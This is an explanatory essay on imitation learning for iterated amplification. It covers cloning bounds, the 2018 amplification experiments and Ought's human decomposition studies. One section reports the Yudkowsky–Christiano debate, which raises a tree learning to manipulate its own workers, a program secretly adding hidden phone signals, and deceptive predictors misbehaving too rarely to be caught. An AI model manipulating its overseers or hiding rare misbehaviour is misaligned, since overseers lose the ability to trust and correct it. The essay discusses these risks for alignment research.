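
DAgger suits question trees unusually well. A driving instructor has to judge what they would do halfway through somebody else's skid, but a worker can open a workspace they have never seen and simply take the next action, because the design already requires this of everyone. (Christiano and colleagues' continual updating of H′ is close in spirit.)

DAgger brings a worker model closer to its demonstrator, but it can't teach the model to notice errors the demonstrator would miss. If the subanswer for 300 × 19 comes back as "banana", a person labeling that workspace would ask the question again, and the model can learn to do the same. If it comes back as 5,600 instead of 5,700, the person will probably just add 1,596, and the model will learn to do that too. The demonstrator doesn't recover from this mistake, so u is large.

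### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for asking demonstrators for fresh labels. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about plain behavioural cloning with log loss, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to what the demonstrator did. Language models are trained this way, as was H′.

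In their simplest case, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the set of policies the learner can choose from includes the demonstrator's. If there are |Π| policies in that set and the learner has n complete traces, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's expected payoff falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total payoff. The number of steps doesn't appear separately. If the only thing that counts is a correct final answer, R is 1 whether the trace has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step earns its own payoff, R grows with the number of steps, so the shortfall grows in proportion and not with the square.

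The improvement comes from measuring errors over whole traces. The older argument uses the average error per step and assumes each error could spoil everything after it. Foster and colleagues use the probability that the model and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trace. The two face the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. With enough traces the model will seldom make a mistake, so what it does after one hardly matters.

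The formula also gives some idea of how much data this could take. With a million candidate policies, δ at 5% and R equal to 1, about 1,400 traces are enough to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 10 percentage points. A neural network can represent far more policies. One with just a million yes-or-no settings would need about 55 million traces for the same guarantee, if every combination of settings counts as a separate policy. A real network may learn from far fewer, since the guarantee covers the worst case, but the guarantee depends strongly on narrowing the set of candidate policies before training starts.

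Several of the conditions are demanding for a worker model. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as the networks people would use do. If each step had its own policy, the extra dependence on the number of steps would return. The workers' real policy must also be among those the learner can choose from. A network may be unable to represent that policy, or the policy may depend on things the workspace doesn't show, such as a colleague's remark. Foster and colleagues extend their results to some cases where this second condition doesn't fully hold, but leave a full study of such cases to others.

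Inconsistent workers make learning slower. When a demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of traces, so halving it takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many. The size of this slower term depends on how much the random choices affect the payoff. If a worker computing 384 × 19 starts with 300 × 19 on Monday and 384 × 20 on Tuesday, the inconsistency slows learning only a little if both lead to 7,296. Checking a suspicious subanswer on Monday and ignoring it on Tuesday slows learning much more.

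The result also assumes that the model acts in the same environment that produced the traces. This could hold if people filled every workspace in a tree and copies of the worker model later replaced all those people at once. The whole tree would then count as one trace, and n would be the number of recorded trees. The assumption doesn't hold when a half-trained answering model supplies the subanswers, because odd subanswers are then common even if the worker model makes no mistakes. Fresh labels are still safer in that case.

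Foster and colleagues found that the gap between imitator and demonstrator didn't grow with the length of the task in simulated walking and an Atari game, where the demonstrators were trained programs. Their simplified tests on generating text gave a similar but less clear-cut result. They also proved that, for policies that share parameters, no method of querying the demonstrator can do better in general than imitating recorded demonstrations without further assumptions. They caution that practical complications outside their analysis may still favour querying.

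### Copying a crowd

All these bounds compare a model with one demonstrator. A worker model would learn from many people, and a model that blends their behavior may do better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every person sees the same questions and contributes equally. Under these assumptions, a model that faithfully imitates a group of people can never beat the best of them, even with unlimited data. For example, if three people get 60%, 70% and 80% of the questions right, a model that answers like each of them a third of the time will get 70%.

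The model can beat the best person it copies if it stops reproducing the whole spread of people's answers. Suppose four out of ten workers answer a question correctly and the other six give six different wrong answers. A model that reproduces this spread is right 40% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer is right every time. Lowering a language model's temperature setting moves it from the first behaviour towards the second, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the people in the training data. The vote can also help when there is only one demonstrator, if that person's mistakes are random.

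Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on records of human chess games, limiting each model to games between players rated below a cap. At a sampling temperature near zero, the models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a relatively small number of positions where a typical player might blunder, but different players would blunder differently. The model trained with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it copied. The researchers think this is because stronger players vary less in their moves, and the data support that explanation for positions common enough to compare. They also stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert could have had.

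Workers often make the same mistakes, which a vote then confirms. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this case from the chess experiment. They built a large web of invented facts and gave simulated experts different mixtures of true and false beliefs about it. When the false beliefs were independent, a model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When errors were shared, the model needed experts to write more about the topics they knew than about those they didn't. With enough such experts, it came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts.

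Ought's design could easily lose this second benefit. If the system assigns workspaces at random, a lawyer contributes as many steps on engineering as an engineer does, so the traces don't give the better-informed person more weight. Sending workspaces to people who know the subject, or letting workers decline them, would restore some of the benefit.

The most difficult case in the study is a question that no expert could answer alone. One expert might know which city a person was born in, and another might know which river runs through that city. Abreu and colleagues gave a model the person and asked directly for the river. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from which facts tend to appear together. More varied phrasing in the training data raised accuracy to 37%. When the model first wrote down the city, splitting the question into two that individual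 experts could answer, accuracy rose above 60%.

This result is the strongest theoretical support in the imitation literature for working in visible steps. When nobody knows the answer to a question, splitting it tends to produce several questions that someone can answer. But the test was small. It used invented facts, required joining only two of them, and made the right split obvious from the wording. A transit comparison can be split in hundreds of ways, and the simulated experts never had to choose how to split a question.

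### Values and imperfect copies

When workers differ over what is important, majority voting treats their disagreement as noise. Suppose 60% of them would choose a cheaper transit line and 40% would rather serve more neighbourhoods. A faithful copy reproduces that split, but at a low temperature the model acts like a majority vote and picks the cheaper line every time. In either case, the model inherits a bias that nearly all the workers share. Workers could perhaps use the tree to look for such biases, but the workers who answer would have them too.

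Yudkowsky doubted that good values in each worker would produce good behaviour in the tree, even if the copying worked. He compared the workers to a person who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook without understanding them, and whose own taste in food has no influence on the restaurant orders they write. Similarly, kind and careful workers who each see a small part of a huge computation may not know whether it is helping anybody. Christiano replied that bad behaviour in a large system comes from specific pressures, such as a search for whatever scores highest. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search and combine them without introducing one. Both agreed that if this failed and the tree ended up searching for answers its own workers would approve of, it might learn to manipulate them. Christiano said this would put the plan "back to square one".

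They also agreed that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid a problem with other kinds of training. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add the signals. But Yudkowsky argued that copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from that player's own. A system that can copy a person this closely might therefore already be dangerous.

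Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with an imperfect copy that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent, but not with one that merely passed for human in conversation, since it could differ in any way that people fail to notice. Log loss on traces doesn't establish which of these a worker model will resemble. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said that his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer could inspect a weaker model's internals, and that other methods could find the situations where the model was likely to behave badly.

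Yudkowsky also estimated how much human data it would take to check copies by comparing them with people. In the scheme he considered, a million powerful predictors each forecast what a person will do, and a real person supplies the answer whenever they disagree. Deceptive predictors could misbehave so rarely that catching them would take, by his rough count, about 14 million samples, each a full day of someone's thinking. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor might be enough, though the total could still be large with a million predictors. He had become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons, and by then put more hope in verifying models and making their workings transparent.

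## Experiments with a program in the human's place

Christiano and colleagues measured how many demonstrations a worker model needed, using a program instead of a person as the demonstrator. On five puzzles, the worker model, H′, learned to take the program's place after 6,000 to 24,000 calls to it. When OpenAI announced the work in October 2018, it explained that a real human would introduce complications and that it planned to use one later. Tasks beyond human ability were also too hard for a prototype. The researchers could compute the right answers to the puzzles and grade the models against them, which nobody can do for the design of a transit system.

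### One trace in full

One of the puzzles is to find where an item ends up after many moves. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items sent to the same one, and σᵏ(x) is where x ends up after k moves. Suppose the items are the numbers 0 to 7 and σ adds 3, wrapping round to 0 after 7, so that σ(4) = 7 and σ(7) = 2. The task is then to find σ¹³(0).

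The program H splits every such question by one of two rules, depending on whether the number of moves is even or odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H asks for six moves, then six more from wherever those end, then one more.

| Step | What H has learned so far | What H does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the question, σ¹³(0) | Asks for σ⁶(0) |
| 2 | σ⁶(0) = 2 | Asks for σ⁶(2) |
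| 3 | σ⁶(2) = 4 | Asks for σ(4) |
| 4 | σ(4) = 7 | Answers 7 |

The system stores this as (σ¹³(0), σ⁶(0), 2, σ⁶(2), 4, σ(4), 7, 7), where the last 7 is H's own answer. The answering model, X, supplied the 2 and the 4. The third subquestion, σ(4), is what Christiano and colleagues call a primitive question, a look-up that the system always answers immediately and correctly.

The question's context is the full list of where σ sends each item. X reads the whole list, which has 64 entries in the hardest version of this task. H and H′ never see the whole list, and learn about σ only through look-ups and X's answers. Christiano and colleagues wanted the method to work for contexts too large for a person to take in, such as a hundred-page design document. A worker would look at small parts of it as needed.

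H′ has four predictions to learn from this trace: the three subquestions and the final answer. The number of moves is in binary, so 13 is 1101. Dropping the last digit leaves 110, which is 6, and the dropped digit determines whether H asks for an extra move. H′ can copy everything else using its built-in mechanism for copying symbols from earlier steps. None of this requires knowledge of σ, so the same small rule works for every permutation.

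Once H′ takes over from H, the same question yields a training pair for X: σ¹³(0) and 7, together with the list for σ.

At first X's answers are random and many of the pairs are wrong. If X returns 5 for σ⁶(0) and then correctly returns 7 for σ⁶(5), H′ looks up σ(7) and answers 2. But questions about two or three moves need only look-ups, so H′ can answer those correctly without X. Once X has learned them, H′ can correctly answer questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to the task's maximum of 63.

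This progression depends on which questions X practises. If the system drew the number of moves evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of questions would involve two or three moves, and more than half would involve 32 or more. Christiano and colleagues gave each of the five ranges an equal chance, so a fifth of the questions came from the easiest range. They list this among their simplifications, because the puzzles came with a convenient set of questions. For a realistic task, a designer would have to build a set that covers the questions people care about and every subquestion that might come up in answering them.

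Fully decomposing σᵏ(x) takes exactly k look-ups, the same as following the moves one at a time. X has six network layers for reading the context and three for answering, so it presumably uses a shorter method for 63 moves.

### Five tasks and their counts

The other four tasks work in the same way, each with its own decomposition program.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
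|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k moves? | Two runs of half as many moves, plus one move if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition of x, evaluate y and z, then look up f for those values | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the connected group of points that contains x? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask for the label of that point's group | 20,000 |
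| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

It isn't clear whether a "call" means a whole trace or one decision within it. σ¹³(0) would count as one call in the first case and four in the second.

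The two tasks with the most complicated programs have the two highest counts. To find the first point on the route from x to y, the shortest-path program starts by querying X for that point. It then gets a second suggestion, either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks whether x has a link to each suggestion. If x has a link to neither, the program returns a random neighbour. If x has a link to only one, it returns that one. If x has a link to both, it queries X for the distance from each to y and returns the closer one.

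In Evans and colleagues' scheme of levels, every subquestion is easier than the question it came from, but this program requests help with the original question. X improves because a random alternative is sometimes better than its current suggestion. H′ has more to learn here than in the permutation task, because the program's next step depends on the answers it receives.

H′ has to keep training as X changes because X's answers can affect what the program does next. The permutation program treats right and wrong subanswers identically, so X's progress makes little difference to it. But the shortest-path program returns a question mark when subanswers don't fit together, for example when X proposes a first point that x has no link to. The smallest networks have 8 points and 16 links, so a random guess fails that check about three times in four, and early traces often end there. Once X improves,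 the program usually goes on to query X for the remaining distance and add 1. An H′ trained only on early traces would have few examples of those steps.

A human demonstrator would therefore have to stay available for the whole run, instead of handing over a dataset at the start.

Christiano and colleagues generated the subanswers for H′ using a running average of X's parameters over about 1,000 training batches, instead of the latest parameters, so that H′ had to adapt to slower changes. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

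### Compared with training on correct answers

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model by supervised learning on correct answers to the full questions. The X trained by amplification was not given those answers, yet it solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". They tested on new problems, a third of them at size 64, a third at size 8 and the rest at sizes in between. OpenAI said the two methods performed comparably and the aim was to match supervised learning with less information.

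Both methods began with small problems and moved to larger ones when the model could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. In the amplified version, H′ and X produced those answers, so even deciding when to move on didn't require an answer key.

Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one question-answer pair took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′. X then trained on each pair about ten times before the system discarded it, so producing a pair took roughly as much computation as training on it. The researchers ran the two jobs in parallel, which kept the elapsed time the same.

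The method greatly reduced the data that an expert would have to supply. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. X appears to have needed a similar number, but H′ generated them. The shorter runs had 100,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with 64 or 128 questions per context by the end of training. With 64 questions per context throughout, a run would use 320 million questions, or 32 million different question-answer pairs with each pair used ten times. The true figure for those runs is lower because the smaller problems early in training came with fewer questions. Even so, each call to the permutation program probably led to thousands of training pairs.

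Training a model on its own output could have let errors build up, so Christiano and colleagues looked at accuracy separately for each level of difficulty in the permutation task. X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it was learning to copy. That combination was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level easier, because it needed more than one correct subanswer. For example, if X is right 99% of the time on six moves, the combination will be right about 98% of the time on thirteen. X kept practising the easier questions, so its accuracy on them could keep rising while it learned the harder ones.

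### Putting a person back in

Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or on whether a model could learn messy human decompositions. They expected realistic tasks to need far more data, but thought learning to decompose would usually still need much less than learning the whole task, because splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without.

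That argument is about how hard the work is, and it doesn't show how many examples a model needs. A transit planner may find it easy to ask what would make a new line fail, but only after years of watching lines fail, and the model would need to get that background from somewhere.

One commenter on amplification proposed predicting a property of a molecule as a possible counterexample. A network might learn to do this directly from measured examples. Workers in a tree would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics in small steps, and if they didn't know the physics, they would have to discover it first. Learning all those steps could be much harder than learning the prediction. Nobody would need amplification here, because measurements exist, but the example shows that easy steps can add up to something harder to learn than the answer.

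A person would also be far less consistent than the program. Given σ¹³(0), the program always asks for σ⁶(0), while a person might sometimes start with σ¹²(0). (The shortest-path program makes some random choices, but by a fixed rule.) As with the two routes to 384 × 19, this variation should slow learning only a little. Mistakes are more serious. Someone who takes half of 13 to be 7 will ask for σ⁷(0) and get 5, ask for σ⁷(5) and get 2, then look up σ(2) and answer 5. If H′ learns to do the same, the error goes into X's training data.

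Human language is also harder to imitate. Each statement in the experiment was 2 to 8 symbols long, with a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, while people write subquestions in ordinary sentences and can phrase the same one well in many ways. An H′ that starts with no knowledge of English would need a lot of text just to learn to write a sensible question.

No H′ had to identify what kind of question it had been given, either. Evans and colleagues pointed out that each task had a freshly trained model, and that each problem broke down into smaller problems of the same kind. They wanted later projects to train a single model on a wide range of decompositions. A worker on the transit question might have to switch from construction costs to passenger forecasts to a judgment about fairness, and the 2018 counts don't show how many examples a model would need to learn to do that.

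A program can replace the human only if somebody knows how to code the decomposition, and then H′ isn't really necessary, because the system could call the program as often as needed. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited the calls to mimic the expense of a person. Evans and colleagues thought that a network trained in this way was unlikely to beat an existing efficient program, so the value of such experiments was in studying the training. They thought human data was needed in areas such as common-sense reasoning, where nobody can write the program.

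The range of 6,000 to 24,000 calls is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of what a model trained from scratch would need to imitate human work. Collecting 24,000 calls from people would take 6,000 hours at Ought's limit of 15 minutes per workspace.

### Adding mistakes to the program

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, tried to find out what happens when the demonstrator is unreliable. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he planned to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning and deliberately introduce failures into the overseer, the combination of H′ and X that produces X's training answers. He wanted to know when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers it, and so whether the scheme always needs an explicit remedy such as Christiano's reliability amplification. Christiano funded the work.

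The original code was hard for outsiders to use. William Saunders, one of Evans's co-authors, had modified it and added a logic puzzle. Möhn made it run on an ordinary computer and added a way to inject errors into the overseer. He released this version with a short note, *usable implementation of ida available*.

Möhn's first experiments used the original supervised training with a tiny model on easy versions of the tasks. He was encouraged that X learned to be more reliable than the overseer that supplied its training answers. Christiano and colleagues had found that X was always a little less reliable than the overseer. The two findings are compatible. In the original experiment, X lagged mostly because it had not yet learned to copy its target. But when some of the target's mistakes are random, X can do better than the target by learning the most common answer, which works like the majority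 vote in the chess experiment.

The permutation task shows how much this could matter. Suppose the overseer makes a random mistake on 10% of questions, on top of any mistakes in the subanswers. If X reproduced the errors as often as they appeared in its training data, it would be right 90% of the time on two or three moves. For four to seven moves, the overseer needs two correct subanswers and no mistake of its own:

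0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%.

The same calculation gives an accuracy of 48% for eight to fifteen moves, 21% for the next range and 4% for the hardest, ignoring mistakes that happen to cancel. If X instead learns to give the most common answer, its subanswers are nearly always right. The overseer's accuracy then stays close to 90% at every level, and X can keep filtering out the remaining errors.

Like a vote, this can't correct a mistake that H always makes, such as taking half of 13 to be 7. Möhn's result is therefore encouraging about careless mistakes but has little bearing on shared misconceptions.

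It is also a single result from a very small study. Möhn wrote that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He had meant the small runs to expose such problems before he paid for larger ones. According to his post *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, two grant applications then failed, and he stopped in March 2020. He thought he should have spent longer studying machine learning before trying to produce results.

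Later that year, Hubinger proposed an extension in which the amplified system (the human helped by copies of the model) would both supply training answers and inspect the model from time to time as training changed it. In the 2018 experiment, X was judged only by its answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), an Ought paper on improving decompositions by hand, named distillation as one way to make complex decompositions competitive in cost with asking a model for the answer directly. It described essentially all the decompositions in earlier work as fairly simple, even those that made hundreds of model calls.

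## The traces Ought collected from human participants

Before Ought recorded groups of people splitting questions into parts, it tried to predict the judgments people reach after thinking for a while. A considered judgment can take hours of research, so a large training set of them would cost too much, but a first guess takes seconds. The project's web page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes training a model mostly on quick guesses to predict considered judgments. The model should also flag unfamiliar cases for human guidance, as a worker model does when it abstains.

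### Predicting judgments without the steps

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks. In the first, participants made rough comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, had another minute to revise it, and then had three more minutes to make a final judgment. In the second, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They had more time for this task, including up to six minutes for the last stage, and could search the web.

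Volunteers supplied about 25,000 judgments. The researchers had first tried Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but struggled to design a payment scheme that didn't give workers a reason to look up the answers to the comparisons or to enter 50% every time.

Each model had to predict one person's final probability for one question. To imitate a project that could collect only a few slow judgments, the researchers withheld many of them from the training data. In the most extreme version, only 3% of person-question pairs kept the final judgment. The table gives the mean squared error, so predicting 70% for someone who said 90% gives a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04.

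| Method | Comparisons, all final judgments | Comparisons, 3% kept | Politics, all final judgments | Politics, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that learns a profile of each person and question | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Matrix method of the kind used to recommend films | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

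The best model's typical error was about 31 percentage points on the comparisons, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%, and 35 on the political statements. The regression ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It used only other people's judgments of the same question, so it had no basis for a prediction when a question was new. A worker model would face a new question in almost every workspace.

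Hiding nearly all the final judgments from a model did little damage because the quick and slow judgments in this dataset were more alike than the researchers had wanted. The result therefore doesn't show that quick judgments can replace slow ones in general. The data had other flaws. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from the text which questions people would find hard.

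Two of the researchers, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, also tried predicting the judgments by hand from the training data. Ought reported that they did about as well as simple models and found the task very difficult. This is some evidence that the algorithms weren't missing patterns a person would easily spot, though only two people tried.

The project used about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for what Ought considered relatively little scientific gain. Ought put off further work on the problem until it could use data from its decomposition experiments. Evans and colleagues had similarly suggested that future studies could record the individual steps of people's deliberation, for example by having them write out their reasoning or by logging their web searches.

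### Seven sessions with Mosaic

Ought started recording groups in late 2018. It had planned for a manager to hand out the work, but this was harder than expected, so the developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler to the Mosaic web app. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly across the main questions, and held back each question until its subquestions had answers.

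Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions over two months. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace, except in the last session, which had no time limit.

A person working alone takes 5 to 10 minutes to answer one of these questions. Groups that split a question up took at least one to two hours, roughly 6 to 24 times as long, and solved only a few of the questions they attempted. In the second session, for example, participants worked on five questions, which left only two hours of work for each question even with ten people and no discussion.

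Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It found decomposition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but warned that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

The seven sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time and produced few examples to learn from. At 90 seconds per visit, that makes at most 2,000 visits to a workspace, and the real number must be lower because participants spent part of the time discussing strategy. If they spent half of it that way, they made about 1,000 visits. One visit could include several actions, so a model might get somewhat more training examples than visits. For comparison, H′ needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to a program that followed fixed rules.

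The participants were also less isolated than Ought's design assumed. At 90 seconds per workspace, one person could visit 40 workspaces in an hour. With five active questions, that is about eight visits to each tree, enough to learn something about the passage and what other people were trying to do. Participants also talked to each other in a chat, so some of their moves may have depended on information that wasn't in their workspace.

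Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and perhaps made the problem harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting the text that passes in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters. This would probably give a model better behaviour to copy, because the people it learned from would not be rushing. But someone who spends ten minutes on 400 characters can do a lot of thinking without writing any of it down.

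To save time, Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets. An oracle answered a subquestion directly when it was already clear that people could answer it by splitting it, which left the more informative subquestions to everyone else. The other participants' traces can still be used for training, since a worker model never has to produce the subanswers it receives, but they include few examples of people handling bad subanswers.

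Participants hadn't settled on common norms either. For example, they hadn't agreed whether to use all the time available for a subquestion or return any they couldn't use well. They collected proposals in a shared document but did not yet follow them consistently. Two people might therefore do opposite things in the same workspace, and the trace wouldn't show why.

### Ten-minute turns in Relay

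Ought (2018) estimated that its experiments in the second half of that year took about 100 participant-hours, split evenly between Mosaic and a simpler app called Relay. Ben Goldhaber built Relay to find out how people would divide up a problem if the software didn't make them ask subquestions. Relay participants took turns in a single shared workspace. Each had ten minutes with a document and a programming tool, then left their notes for the next person.

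The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. One puzzle in the collection is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting the original.

The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 problems, and they solved four of the problems. An "attempt" seems to mean one person's ten-minute turn, since 281 such turns come to 46.8 hours. On average, then, each problem received about seven turns and each person took fewer than three.

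The participants had very little practice. Ought found that people usually needed several turns to get a feel for the exercise, because they had to stop trying to make as much progress as possible and instead leave the problem in better shape for the next person. Many participants probably never learned to do this. Some couldn't have solved the puzzles on their own, and some introduced bugs that the next person had to find in a stranger's code. Without knowing how many of the puzzles these people could have solved alone, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to splitting the work.

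A worker model would also have more trouble learning from Relay than from Mosaic. A participant may make dozens of decisions in ten minutes of reading, thinking and editing, but the final notes explain only some of them. Writing tests for parts of the problem seemed to help participants, and it would be useful for models too, because a test can catch a mistake whether a person or a model made it.

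### A platform with thousands of users

In 2019, Möhn estimated what it would take to collect decompositions on a much larger scale. He imagined a site modelled on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with enough users to answer a main question within three hours at any time of day. The site would let researchers test ideas faster and would also produce training data.

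He assumed that a tree would have 15 to 300 workspaces, with 1 to 5 actions in each. Between 10% and 70% of users would be active, and each active user would take 1 to 10 actions, presumably per day. Users who had worked on one part of a tree might recognise the context of another part, so he assumed that each user could work on only 10% to 70% of its workspaces. A simulation based on these ranges put the number of users needed at 600 to 36,000.

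For example, a tree with 150 workspaces and three actions in each needs 450 actions. A user who takes five actions a day, spread evenly, averages 0.625 actions every three hours, so the site needs 720 active users to finish the tree in three hours. If 40% of users are active, the site needs 1,800 users in total. If each of them can work on only 40% of the tree, it needs 4,500.

Möhn considered his estimates rough and probably too confident. He expected development to take a small team 5 to 15 months. Attracting the users would then take between 1 and 22 months, if the site grew half as fast as Stack Overflow had.

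A site like this would have produced enough traces. At one 450-action tree every three hours, it would have recorded 3,600 actions a day and more than 24,000 in a week. But the traces would have been worth imitating only if the users knew how to split questions well, and Ought was still working with a small group to find out how to do that.

Stuhlmüller replied that Ought would need larger experiments over time and might eventually build something similar. He said the aim so far had been to get good feedback on the setup, not to gather data, so Ought had worked with a few people who already knew the research. The experiments were changing a lot from week to week, and he thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining them at any point and scale up instead.

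### From answering questions to judging answers

The biggest of those changes came in March 2019, when Ought stopped asking participants to break down tasks and began asking them to break down the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of finding all the nouns in a sentence. Participants would previously have had to list the nouns themselves, but after the change they would have to decide which of two proposed answers was better.

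Stuhlmüller compared the earlier experiments to amplification with imitation learning and the new ones to amplification with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. By changing experiments, Ought therefore also moved away from the kind of data that a worker model learns from.

One of Ought's reasons was that if experts or machine-learning systems can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use those answers and concentrate on checking them. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku. Interesting tasks had also turned out to need extremely large trees. Oracles could fill in most of a tree, leaving only the hardest branches, and an adversary could choose those branches by looking for places where decomposition fails. Ought noted that an experiment set up this way was already close to an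 evaluation.

Ought's last reason concerned inexact imitation. A recorded decomposition shows one good way to proceed, but not which departures from it are harmless, so imitation needs some measure of how far a model's action is from the person's. Log loss is one such measure, but it penalises a model that prefers to start 384 × 19 with 384 × 20 when the person started with 300 × 19, even though an evaluator could approve both.

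In the new experiments, a judge chose between two accounts of what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and the other trying to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and a different judge then chose between their answers to each question in the same way. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review.

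These trees also grew very large. After more than two months, one had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, but still no answer to its top-level question.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win. Some interesting tactics did, but many were suited only to the rules of the game or to Pitchfork reviews. Ought decided to have its own staff devise strategies and participants test them. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to train a worker model by recording capable people who worked out their own methods. Somebody has to find a good strategy first, but people who follow a prescribed one should be easier to imitate, since they behave more like the program in the 2018 experiment.

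A shortage of participants doesn't seem to be why Ought stopped collecting data for imitation. By October 2019, more than 60 people together worked over 150 hours a week on its experiments, about three times as many hours as all seven Mosaic sessions combined.

### What Ought released and what it trained on

Ought released some of its human data. The *Predicting Slow Judgments* code repository contains the questions and people's responses from the 2018 project. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) provides the full dataset from a later experiment on claims about film reviews. One expert read a whole review and built a short argument for a claim about it, and another chose quotations to rebut the argument. Judges then saw single steps of an argument, without the rest, and estimated how likely each step was to hold. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, each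 with a written explanation.

The experts had read the entire review, and the judges rated steps that somebody else had written, so those records don't show workers deciding how to split a question. A model could learn from this data to predict a judge's rating and imitate the explanation, but not to choose the next subquestion. Even the ratings would be hard to predict, because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

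In its December 2018 update, Ought linked to an example Mosaic workspace and to the five trees from the second session, and said it had similar data for the other six. Its 2019 and 2020 updates don't mention releasing the Mosaic or Relay traces as a dataset, training a model on them, or returning to predicting slow judgments with data from the decomposition experiments. The resources on Ought's project page include both apps but no collection of traces.

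Ought did train models to split questions in 2019, but on other data. It used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, in two small projects. The first used Complex Web Questions, an existing dataset with questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The system split each question, searched Google for answers to the parts and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

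The second project came closer to a worker model. Ought began compiling its own set of estimation questions with human demonstrations of how to split them. To estimate the number of cells in an adult frog of a particular species, for instance, a person asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divides the first by the second. On questions held back from training, the model's predictions matched the human steps 15% of the time. This figure may understate how often its predictions were sensible, because there can be several good ways to make an estimate. Still, Ought called the results from both projects weak evidence that this kind of training might be promising.

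GPT-2 also needed highly structured demonstrations, with separate fields for a formal version of the question, the two quantities and the calculation that combines them. Mosaic participants wrote in ordinary language with no fixed format, so their traces would probably have been much harder for GPT-2 to learn from.

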